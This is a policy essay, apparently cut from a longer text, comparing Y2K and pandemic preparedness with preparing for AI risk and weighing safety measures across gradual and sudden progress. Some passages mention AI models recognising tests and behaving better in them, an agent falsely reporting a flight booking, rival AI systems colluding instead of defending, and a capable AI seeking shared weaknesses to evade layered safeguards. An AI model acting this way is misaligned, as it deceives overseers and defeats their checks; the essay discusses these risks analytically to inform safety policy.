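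This hurt the credibility of people who had nothing to do with the original warning, though nobody has measured how many people changed their minds about vaccines or the climate because of Y2K. Someone who already distrusted climate scientists may have just found Y2K a convenient example.

In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin thinks hardly anyone in the argument has changed their mind. Programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that worked, while many small businesses remember an expensive warning about a problem they never had. Both memories can be accurate, because a bank and a village shop faced very different risks.

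### Would preparing for AI be similar?

*Y2K*, an essay about AI alignment by a specialist in programming tools, presents the year 2000 repairs as a success that people should hope to repeat, and contrasts them with the poor international response to Covid-19. Companies took early failures seriously, tested their systems and shared what they learned across borders. AI developers could handle their own failures and test results in much the same way.

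The year 2000 problem was much easier than AI safety. Programmers knew what the fault was and could write tools to search for dates in millions of lines of code. Researchers cannot yet search an AI model in the same way for a tendency to deceive people, and they disagree about which faults would be catastrophic.

A company could also see how its systems would behave in 2000 by setting their clocks forward. One commenter on the essay thinks this must have been the decisive advantage, because people could find out cheaply what would happen if they did nothing. No one can run next decade's AI today, and tests of current models may not apply to more capable ones. Unlike the millennium bug, a model could also adapt to the people checking it, by recognising a test and behaving better in it than in ordinary use.

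The date also mattered for the budget, because companies could plan several years of work and stop soon after 1 January 2000. AI has no agreed date, so if progress is gradual, spending could continue for decades without a moment when everyone could see that it was safe to stop. At the 2026 level of $1.8 billion a year, philanthropists would need more than 50 years to spend as much on AI safety as the United States spent on Y2K, before adjusting for inflation. A long pause in AI development could cost more than that amount within a year or two.

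Finally, most owners paid to protect themselves. The Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* explains that the government left each firm and agency responsible for its own repairs so that nobody would neglect them in the hope of a rescue. A bank that did nothing risked losing its own records and customers, and fear of lawsuits pushed companies to spend too much on Y2K. An AI company, by contrast, would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model. Competition could also push it to spend too little on safety, because it could lose business if it slowed down to make the model safer.

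## Pandemic preparedness

Unlike the year 2000 deadline for fixing computer systems, the date of the next pandemic is unknown. Health officials therefore have to pay for protection year after year, decide how seriously to take each outbreak, and justify the expense when no pandemic occurs. A government preparing for a sudden jump in AI capabilities would face the same problems.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

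In January 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of those tested had a common strain, but a few had a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 Americans according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that investigators eventually identified 13 patients with the new virus, one of whom died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 230 recruits had caught it.

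The virus could clearly spread from person to person, but it soon seemed to disappear. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. Later that month, investigators tested 95 people at the base who had feverish respiratory illness and didn't find the virus in any of them. They never found it outside the base either.

The federal government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March 1976 and thought a pandemic was possible, because people under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. They had little time. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers then slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, nobody could make more vaccine for several months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

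David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for everyone and paying the states to give it. He argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. President Gerald Ford accepted Sencer's plan and announced it alongside the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin.

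That autumn, about 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government took over their liability for side effects, which made some people think something was wrong with it. Then three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic, apparently by coincidence. Finally, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000, or roughly 450 in all.

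Officials halted the campaign on 16 December. It had a budget of $137 million, though newspapers had wrongly reported $1.9 billion. In February a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer. Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar still argued that it was better to overreact than to underreact when lives were at stake.

### Making vaccine and giving it

Califano asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) describe how health officials progressively lost credibility. In the chapter *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order within weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate people in October.

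| Choice in March 1976 | If no pandemic comes | If a pandemic comes |
|---|---|---|
| Make no vaccine | No cost | Hardly anyone has protection |
| Make vaccine and store it until another outbreak | The government loses the cost of making and storing it | Some people catch the virus before the vaccine reaches them |
| Make vaccine and give it as soon as possible | The government also pays for the vaccinations, some people suffer side effects, and officials lose credibility | Many people already have protection |

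Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, told Neustadt and Fineberg that the committee based its reasoning on four possible outcomes. It saw avoidable harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. This left out the harm from vaccinating people when there was no pandemic, even though almost every expert Sencer consulted thought there would probably not be one.

Sencer's side reasonably replied that flu might spread faster than officials could vaccinate people. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had warned in February of a pandemic, still defended immediate vaccination decades later (*Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*). Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. But at the actual pace of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken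 about 48 weeks. A visible pandemic would have sped this up, but probably not enough to finish in two months.

Counting only deaths, vaccinating early is easier to defend than the campaign's reputation suggests. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the side effect killed about one in every two million people vaccinated, which would have meant around 110 deaths if everyone had taken the vaccine. A pandemic as deadly as the one in 1957 would have killed roughly 70,000 Americans. If waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating would have failed to save a third of them, vaccinating everyone early would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.5%.

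Separating the decisions would still have let officials use what they learned in the meantime. By October, nearly eight months had passed without another outbreak. But Ford had promised in March to vaccinate everyone and hadn't said what evidence would change his mind. As long as his advisers told him a pandemic was still possible, he had no obvious reason to stop. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to say in advance what would start the vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

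Neustadt and Fineberg also thought the loss of credibility would outlast the campaign, and they expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Nobody measured this effect, but it fits the idea that one famous false alarm does more damage than one more false tornado warning.

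As with pandemics, a government could prepare for an AI emergency without restricting any model yet. It could train inspectors, build secure testing facilities and draft emergency powers. If AI progress turns out to be gradual, the money spent training an inspector is a small loss, while an early ban could cost billions.

### The 2009 pandemic

By 2009, many governments had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Planners expected a pandemic version to kill 91,000 to 210,000 people in France, according to *Rapport d'information* (Milon, 2011), a French Senate report. In January 2009, France's pandemic flu stockpile was worth €592 million.

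The virus that arrived that spring was a different one, H1N1, and most people who caught it recovered without going to hospital. On 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) moved to Phase 6, its highest alert level, which meant a pandemic had begun. The level depended on how widely a virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people.

The declaration nevertheless led to large purchases. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* explains that agreements with governments required some manufacturers to switch to making pandemic vaccine. In France, an Assemblée nationale document gives WHO's two highest alert levels as the reason for activating contracts with Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis. The first orders were for 44 million doses, at €6.25 or €9.34 each before tax.

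Governments soon had too much vaccine. Tests showed that most people needed one dose instead of two, and many had lost interest by the time supplies arrived. Their contracts determined how much governments could save. Spain used contract clauses to cut its order from 37 million doses to 13 million, and Germany saved €133.3 million by cutting its order from 50 million to 34 million, according to Scrip. Britain had ordered 132 million doses. Williams reported in Public Finance that the government could use a break clause with one supplier, Baxter, but had none with GlaxoSmithKline.

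France did worse. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins* reports that national auditors criticised the lack of clauses for adjusting quantities in the vaccine contracts. France paid manufacturers €48.5 million in compensation for cancelled orders and used only 13.4% of the roughly 44 million doses it received. Including the compensation and tax, the vaccine cost €382.7 million, or about €65 for each dose used. France later burned about 19 million doses (*L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks*).

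The auditors also criticized the plan itself. It tied French measures to WHO's alert levels, so officials risked having to take steps that didn't suit conditions in France. Planners had given little attention to the section on vaccination because they hadn't expected to need it. A plan for the worst virus was therefore less helpful against a mild one than the planners had assumed.

Britain's response to swine flu cost £1.2 billion, of which £654 million went on preparation. Early warnings suggested that 65,000 people in Britain could die, but the official toll was 457, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. The government's independent review still judged the response proportionate.

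### Did WHO exaggerate?

Critics accused WHO of weakening its definition of a pandemic just before declaring one, so that manufacturers could profit. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story rejected the conspiracy theory but agreed that the definition had changed. They blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

Fineberg, by then one of the most experienced students of such mistakes, chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's conduct. WHO published its findings as *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). One WHO web page had said that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition required only that a disease spread widely. WHO staff changed such pages to try to make them consistent but didn't explain why, which made the changes look like a cover-up. WHO also kept secret the names of its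 emergency advisers, some of whom had declared possible conflicts of interest.

The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced any decision. WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. Because WHO had appointed the committee, a sceptic might want further evidence, but the committee had access to internal documents and published plenty of criticism.

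The best answer to the charge of exaggeration is that governments had to order vaccine while the severity of the 2009 H1N1 virus was still very uncertain. Among 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, American presidential advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, several times more than the eventual estimate. The pandemic also did more harm than its reputation suggests. Estimates of deaths worldwide range from 105,700 to 395,600, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, and the victims were unusually young.

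Uncertainty about the H1N1 pandemic justified ordering vaccine in the summer of 2009, but not signing contracts that left no way to respond once the uncertainty cleared.

### Were the antiviral drugs worth buying?

Governments also stockpiled antiviral drugs, mainly Tamiflu. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) reports that Britain spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu over seven years and £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza. Patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu between 2009 and 2013. The government wrote off 10 million units, including £74 million worth that it had to discard because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored them.

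The drug may also have worked less well than officials assumed. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it was unclear from the trials whether it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Britain had justified its stockpile by assuming that antivirals would reduce both hospital admissions and deaths by 40% to 50%.

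Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, object that trials on people with mild flu shouldn't decide how to treat severe cases. The auditors thought some stockpile was probably justified even on cautious assumptions. A member of the parliamentary committee that examined their findings complained that the stockpile's size rested on "judgement rather than on evidence" (PharmaTimes' *MPs demand trial transparency after Tamiflu stockpile review*).

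A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right. The two drugs cost about £80 million a year. *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, an independent review by Hine (2010), reports that Britain's worst-case plan was for 750,000 extra deaths. If a pandemic that bad has a one-in-200 chance of starting in any year, the expected toll is 3,750 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the stockpile pays for itself by preventing 40 of these deaths a year, or about 1%.

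The trials were far too small to detect a 1% reduction in deaths, so they can't settle whether the stockpile was worth buying. But if the worst case has only a one-in-2,000 chance each year, the drugs would have to prevent about 11% of deaths to be worth buying, and doubts about them would matter much more. The auditors also found that, in the government's own model, covering half the population instead of a quarter added little benefit. Drugs for the first quarter were therefore a much better buy than drugs for the second, unless officials couldn't get them to the people at highest risk.

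### Covid-19

The next pandemic came after years of warnings. Fineberg's committee concluded in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. Of the 128 countries that reported their progress to WHO, as few as 10% had fully built the capacities that international rules required by 2012. Fineberg repeated the warning in 2014. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by WHO and the World Bank, warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

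Many emergency stocks had run down by early 2020. The United States distributed tens of millions of N95 masks in 2009 and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 its national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million surgical masks, together around 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. France had about 1.7 billion masks in 2009, but by early 2020 the state had 117 million surgical masks and no reserve of the more protective kind.

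Britain had ranked pandemic flu as its top national risk, above a major terrorist attack (UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*). Its antiviral drugs did not work against a coronavirus because they block an enzyme that coronaviruses don't have. In 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

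In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a Global Health Security Index that gave 195 countries scores out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54. The United States and Britain then had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand had very few deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. Several studies in 2020 found that high scores didn't predict better results, and some found that high scores were associated with more reported deaths.

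Those comparisons had two serious flaws. Countries with good laboratories detect and report more of their Covid-19 deaths. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 is far more dangerous to old people. Suppose the disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 would lose about 1.1% of those infected, while one where 3% are over 65 would lose about 0.25%. The older country would have to prevent more than three quarters of its infections to match the younger one's death rate.

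A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators corrected for much of this. The population's age explained about 47% of the variation in the infection fatality rate. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with either infections or the fatality rate. Infections were lower where people trusted one another more, and if that relationship was causal, raising trust to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections.

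In a more favourable 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, because these include Covid-19 deaths that a country failed to report. The United States remained a clear exception.

The later study measures the outcome people care about most, so it weakens the claim that preparedness was useless. But well-prepared countries are also richer and better governed, and neither study can show how the same country would have fared with a lower score. The index mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, laws and plans, and couldn't measure whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. Similarly, an AI company's published safety plan doesn't show whether the company will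 follow it.

### The price of being ready

WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that lost economic output would total $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Also in 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that an adequate preparedness system would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide, including about $10.5 billion in new international funding. An expert panel appointed by the G20 governments had asked for $15 billion a year in new international funding.

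The full $31.1 billion a year for preparedness is about 0.03% of world output, compared with the nearly 4% of GDP that Charles Jones estimates Americans gave up in response to Covid-19. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 starts once every 50 years on average, the expected loss is $276 billion a year. Preparedness would then pay for itself by avoiding about 11% of that loss, even without counting the lives saved. If such a pandemic comes once a century, preparedness would have to avoid about 23%.

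The studies of preparedness scores give some reason to doubt that these thresholds are as easy to meet as they look. A country can pay for laboratories and still respond late. The estimates also assume a good system, and a government could spend the same amount on the wrong drugs.

### Panic and neglect

Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, described a "cycle of panic and neglect" in pandemic funding. After a frightening outbreak, politicians pay for plans, staff and supplies. During several years without another outbreak, the supplies expire, experienced staff leave, and a finance minister looking for savings cuts a budget that seems to achieve nothing. Voters rarely punish the cut until the next outbreak, when a different government may be in office.

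The main American grant for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. Overspending can make later neglect worse. Roselyne Bachelot, France's health minister in 2009, was mocked across the country for buying too much vaccine, and her successors had little reason to risk the same by buying too many masks. In 2020, many of the people who had mocked her decided she had been right.

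Governments waste money in both phases of the cycle of panic and neglect. In a panic, they compete for scarce goods and accept bad contracts, as France did in 2009. During neglect, they lose trained people they later have to replace in a hurry. A smaller budget lasting 20 years would probably protect people better than a large one that disappeared after three. AI safety funding, which has roughly tripled in a year of alarming progress, could collapse in the same way if progress slowed.

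### General capacity and stockpiles

A stockpile made for one threat is valuable only if that threat arrives before the stock expires. General capacity, such as disease surveillance, laboratories and ways of making new vaccines quickly, can help against many threats and is also useful in ordinary years. WHO's review committee recommended vaccinating high-risk people against seasonal flu partly because this gives countries practice in making and distributing vaccine.

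South Korea's response to Covid-19 showed the value of laboratories. After MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By mid-March 2020, the country had tested more than 250,000 people for Covid-19, while the United States was still struggling to distribute working tests.

Vaccine platforms helped even more. They let developers reuse most of a design and change only the part that matches a new virus. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first messenger-RNA vaccine on 2 December. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. Much of the earlier work on this technology had nothing to do with pandemics.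 BioNTech, which developed the first of these vaccines, had worked mainly on cancer.

General capacity still takes time to produce a vaccine. About 1.5 million people had officially died of Covid-19 before that first authorisation, and a stockpile of the right vaccine could have saved many of them. Suppose a matching stockpile would prevent 30% of the damage from a pandemic and a non-matching one none, while general capacity of the same price would prevent 10% whatever the disease. The stockpile is the better purchase if the chance of a match is above one in three. Planners before 2020 could reasonably have thought the next pandemic had more than a one in three chance of being flu, but they had much less reason to stockpile for a particular strain or rely on one drug.

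A stockpile can also be fairly general. Masks, for example, work to some degree against any respiratory virus. In AI, a filter that blocks one known way of misusing one model is like a vaccine against a single strain. Skilled testers and secure computer systems are more general, like laboratories and masks, although nobody knows how well they would work against an AI far more capable than today's.

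### How to judge preparation when nothing has happened

Supplies can be worth buying even if they expire unused. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* puts the risk of a flu pandemic at 3% to 4% a year. At that rate, there is only a 19% to 25% chance that a pandemic will start before a drug with a seven-year shelf life expires. A government should therefore expect to throw away most of what it buys and budget for replacements from the start.

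An auditor can ask better questions during a quiet period, such as whether the capacity exists and whether the original assumptions still hold. Officials can test capacity with surprise exercises instead of questionnaires. In 1976 a CDC adviser, Russell Alexander, asked Sencer in effect what evidence would make him change course, and got no clear answer. Sencer was also proud of refusing to give a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should publish their answers to Alexander's question and attach probabilities to their main assumptions, so that later reviewers could compare them with events.

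The comparison with AI is limited in an important way because pandemics recur, so their yearly chance can be estimated from past events. Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which is a rate of a little under 4% a year. Because four events is a small sample, a standard statistical calculation gives a plausible range of about 1% to 9%. Severity is even less certain, since the 1918 pandemic killed perhaps a hundred times as many people as the one in 2009. Still, if 20 years pass without a pandemic, a health minister can point out that a gap that long had a 44% chance of happening at a rate of 4% a year.

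A minister responsible for AI can't make that reply, because nobody has seen a sudden jump to superintelligence and so there is no frequency to estimate. Quiet years are weak evidence about the risk, since the AI systems of 2035 may be able to do things that those of 2026 could not. Twenty years without a catastrophe could mean that the danger was never large, or that AI had only just become capable of causing one.

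## Which safety measures help in both worlds

A minister who cannot tell whether quiet years are reassuring can still look for safety measures that are worthwhile whether AI progress is gradual or discontinuous. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI policies into four groups with this in mind.

- Some policies strengthen society against shocks of any kind, for example by supporting a free press and a fair labour market.
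- Others build the knowledge and skills that later decisions will need, through research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
- Direct protection includes early warning systems, defences against known risks, compulsory reports of accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- The remaining policies spread AI, and power over it, more widely. Governments could encourage open models and competition, and have several regulators instead of one.

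Narayanan and Kapoor call everything except the last group "no regret". They accept that spreading AI widely would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still do it, cautiously, while making sure governments could change course.

A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every world considered, so it is better than doing nothing. Its regret in the strict sense can still be large if a better option was available. In the first invented example, the core package was better than doing little in both worlds but had a regret of 20 in the discontinuous world.

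A whole group of policies can't be labeled as helping in both worlds, because each policy's cost depends on its details. Few people oppose a free press, but Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which the companies would count as a cost.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies for the United States and ends with several no-regret first steps. According to RAND's February 2026 summary, Mazarr's later work recommends building AI competence in government, teaching AI skills across society, improving the information people receive, cutting bureaucracy and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity. His main aim is to make the country more competitive, yet his advice overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Most of these steps would be sensible even if AI posed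 no unusual danger, so their popularity is weak evidence of how well they would work against a superintelligence.

### RAND's case for resilience

Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries will need it because AI accidents will become routine. The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in ways no designer foresaw. AI agents act quickly inside systems that are already complex and tightly connected.

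Jackson describes four futures, ranging from occasional small accidents to damage that far exceeds AI's benefits. He argues that a country that adopts advanced AI late but handles accidents better could overtake the country that had it first. In his illustration, the late adopter's accidents cost only 5% less than the first country's.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and that accidents cost the leader 95 a year and a country that starts five years later 90.25. The leader then gains 5 a year and the late starter 9.75, so the late starter's total gains would catch up about ten years after the leader started. If accidents cost them only 20 and 19 a year, catching up would take 405 years. Resilience is therefore a strong national advantage only if accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth. If accidents are milder, countries would have to justify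 resilience by the damage it prevents.

Many of the measures Jackson proposes are cheap. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that one mistake isn't repeated thousands of times. A power company can keep the ability to run its grid without AI. Data centres can prepare to shut down one customer's faulty system without cutting off everyone else. Few companies seem ready for this, since only one in five firms in a survey he cites had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

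Companies also have too little reason to pay for resilience, because some of the damage falls on others. A fault at the security firm CrowdStrike, for example, spread disruption through its customers. Jackson compares this to the period after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when firms hesitated to protect themselves because a less careful neighbour could still expose them to harm.

His paper sets aside the most extreme futures, including human extinction, and says doing so is not an argument against prevention. It makes a good case for resilience against accidents that society can survive. A power company can restore the grid and fix the fault after an accident, but a hostile superintelligence might attack again in a different way while the company was still recovering.

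In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea of resilience to rivalry between states. They draw on the Cold War and want to make the systems that support AI harder to disrupt, partly to deter conflict over AI.

### Eleven measures compared

The verdicts below are judgements, and a badly designed version of any measure could do worse.

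| Measure | Benefit if progress is gradual | Benefit if progress is discontinuous | Main cost | Can people undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | More reliable products | Possibly decisive, but unproven | Money, researchers, perhaps faster capabilities | Yes | Worth having in both |
| Independent testing | Finds faults before customers do | Early warning, if testers get access in time | Staff time and false reassurance | Yes | Worth having in both |
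| Transparency and incident reporting | Regulators learn from real failures | A secret jump is harder to hide | Paperwork | Yes | Worth having in both |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes ordinary misconduct | May reveal a hidden danger | Some leaked secrets and mistaken claims | The law, but not a leak | Worth having in both |
| Government expertise | Better rules and purchases | Officials can act sooner | Salaries | Yes, but rebuilding takes years | Worth having in both |
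| Cyber defence | Large, because attacks already happen | Moderate | High, and spread across many organisations | Yes | Worth having in both |
| DNA synthesis screening | Helps against existing bioterrorism | Blocks one route to a pandemic | Small delay and cost per order | Yes | Worth having in both |
| Security of model weights | Protects trade secrets and limits misuse | Large | Slower research | The security, but not a theft | Basic protection in both; the strictest is a bet |
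| Open release | More competition and research | Small, and could spread dangerous abilities | Misuse | No | Depends on the model |
| Licensing | Small | Large, if officials judge well | Delay and fewer competitors | With difficulty | A bet |
| Pause | Very small | Large, if rivals also stop | Lost products and growth | The rule, but not the lost years | A bet |

Both sides of the debate over how fast AI will progress accept much of this. In July 2025, members of the two camps attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Three of *AI 2027*'s authors then joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

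"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", a joint essay by people who expect rapid progress and people who expect gradual progress, says that nobody has solved alignment and that every AI system should be treated as possibly misaligned. It calls for developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire experts and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. It also says that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own.

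When people with such different forecasts support the same measure, its value probably doesn't depend on either forecast. But they can still disagree about whether it is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI's effects even if alignment stays imperfect. Lifland and his *AI 2027* colleagues agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A year after the joint essay, they were asking for an industry-wide pause, which goes far beyond the shared list.

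### Side benefits of safety research

Alignment research can improve ordinary products. The Asterisk essay describes a hypothetical AI agent that tries to book a flight to Paris, gets lost on the airline's website, and then falsely reports that it made the booking. A method that catches such false reports would be valuable to a travel company, and it might also help researchers notice when a much more capable system is hiding something serious.

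This weakens the objection that safety money would be wasted if progress were gradual, but it is a weaker argument for donor funding. A travel company already wants an AI agent that books the right flight, and AI developers already want to sell it one. Outside money adds most when it funds work that customers wouldn't pay for, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. That work is also less certain to be useful if progress is gradual, so donors who fund it risk regretting it.

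The two camps disagree about whether the field neglects everyday harms. Narayanan and Kapoor say safety research focuses heavily on dangerous capabilities, and they want more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It estimates that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on such problems, compared with perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined, a very rough figure from a 2022 projection.

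Both complaints can be right, because they concern different gaps. Many people may study bias while hardly anyone studies how criminals use AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of missing knowledge. Studying this would help in either world by showing which safeguards criminals get around first.

### Testing, reporting and expertise

In a discontinuous world, the value of testing depends on when it happens. If a company spends months using a new model to build the next one, a test just before public release comes too late to warn anyone about that work. The joint essay therefore recommends independent tests during training as well as at the end.

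The paper also predicts that some misalignment will escape detection, so a passed test can mislead people. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of those and passes every safe one. A model that passes has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. That is a useful reduction, but if a company then gave the model enough power to do three times as much damage, the expected damage would be higher than before the test.

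Incident reporting would capture AI failures that existing data misses. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Incident Database takes its cases from the news, so it records only the failures that journalists noticed. Bad advice from a hospital's software may never appear there. Whistleblower protection matters more if progress is sudden and secret, since an employee may then be the only person willing to tell the government what a company's AI can do.

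Officials need enough expertise to understand what they are told. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, warned that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information sharing will probably become inadequate as those companies have more to lose by being open. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, also calls for the government to hire more experts. It objects that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, lacks a statutory basis and adequate funding.

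Broad support for resilience measures has produced little federal action. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to concrete federal measures even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They suggest this is partly because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

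### Protecting computers, laboratories and models

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about cyber defence partly on fuzzers, programs that find faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Even so, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites, and AI could upset the balance again. Schools, hospitals and small government offices are at particular risk because they have few people to fix the faults these tools find.

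The AI Futures Project objects that this approach fails if defenders can't trust their own AI. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to defend against each other make a deal instead. Better cyber defence would be less valuable in that case but still worth funding, because it would reduce ordinary crime and make it harder for weaker AI systems to do damage.

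In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. A bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a recipe, so screening hinders him wherever he found it. But he needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a legal requirement is much more useful than a voluntary scheme with many gaps.

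A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies should protect the weights from theft, but a country also needs other defences because a single theft would defeat that protection.

How much security is worthwhile depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose the best models are 3.6 months ahead of what is publicly available, in line with the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan estimate. At the rate of progress METR reported in November 2026, a thief would gain a model with twice the time horizon of any public model. If time horizons doubled only every four years, the stolen model's would be about 5% longer. Basic protection makes sense in both cases. Security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service slows down everyone who works with the model, so it is worthwhile mainly if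 progress is fast.

### How "robust" can mislead

A measure is robust if it does acceptably well in every world considered, so whether it counts as robust depends, like the minimax choice, on which worlds someone includes. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht recommends a "more robust class of interventions" that would prepare governments and labour markets for human-level AI and give more countries access to it. He expects years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says that most of his argument applies unless there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Someone who fears such an explosion could accept his reasoning and still think it leaves out the main danger.

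A measure that helps in both worlds can still prevent only a small share of the loss in the dangerous one. Suppose a cheap package of measures cuts the loss from 2 to 1 in a gradual world and from 100 to 90 in a discontinuous world. The package is worth having in both, but 90% of the loss in the discontinuous world remains.

Adding more cheap safeguards may not be enough against a very capable AI. If three safeguards each stop 80% of dangerous actions and fail independently, fewer than 1% of those actions get past all three. If all three miss the same actions, 20% get through. Safeguards against accidents are more likely to fail independently, because accidents usually have varied causes. A very capable AI that was trying to evade its safeguards would look for a weakness they shared.

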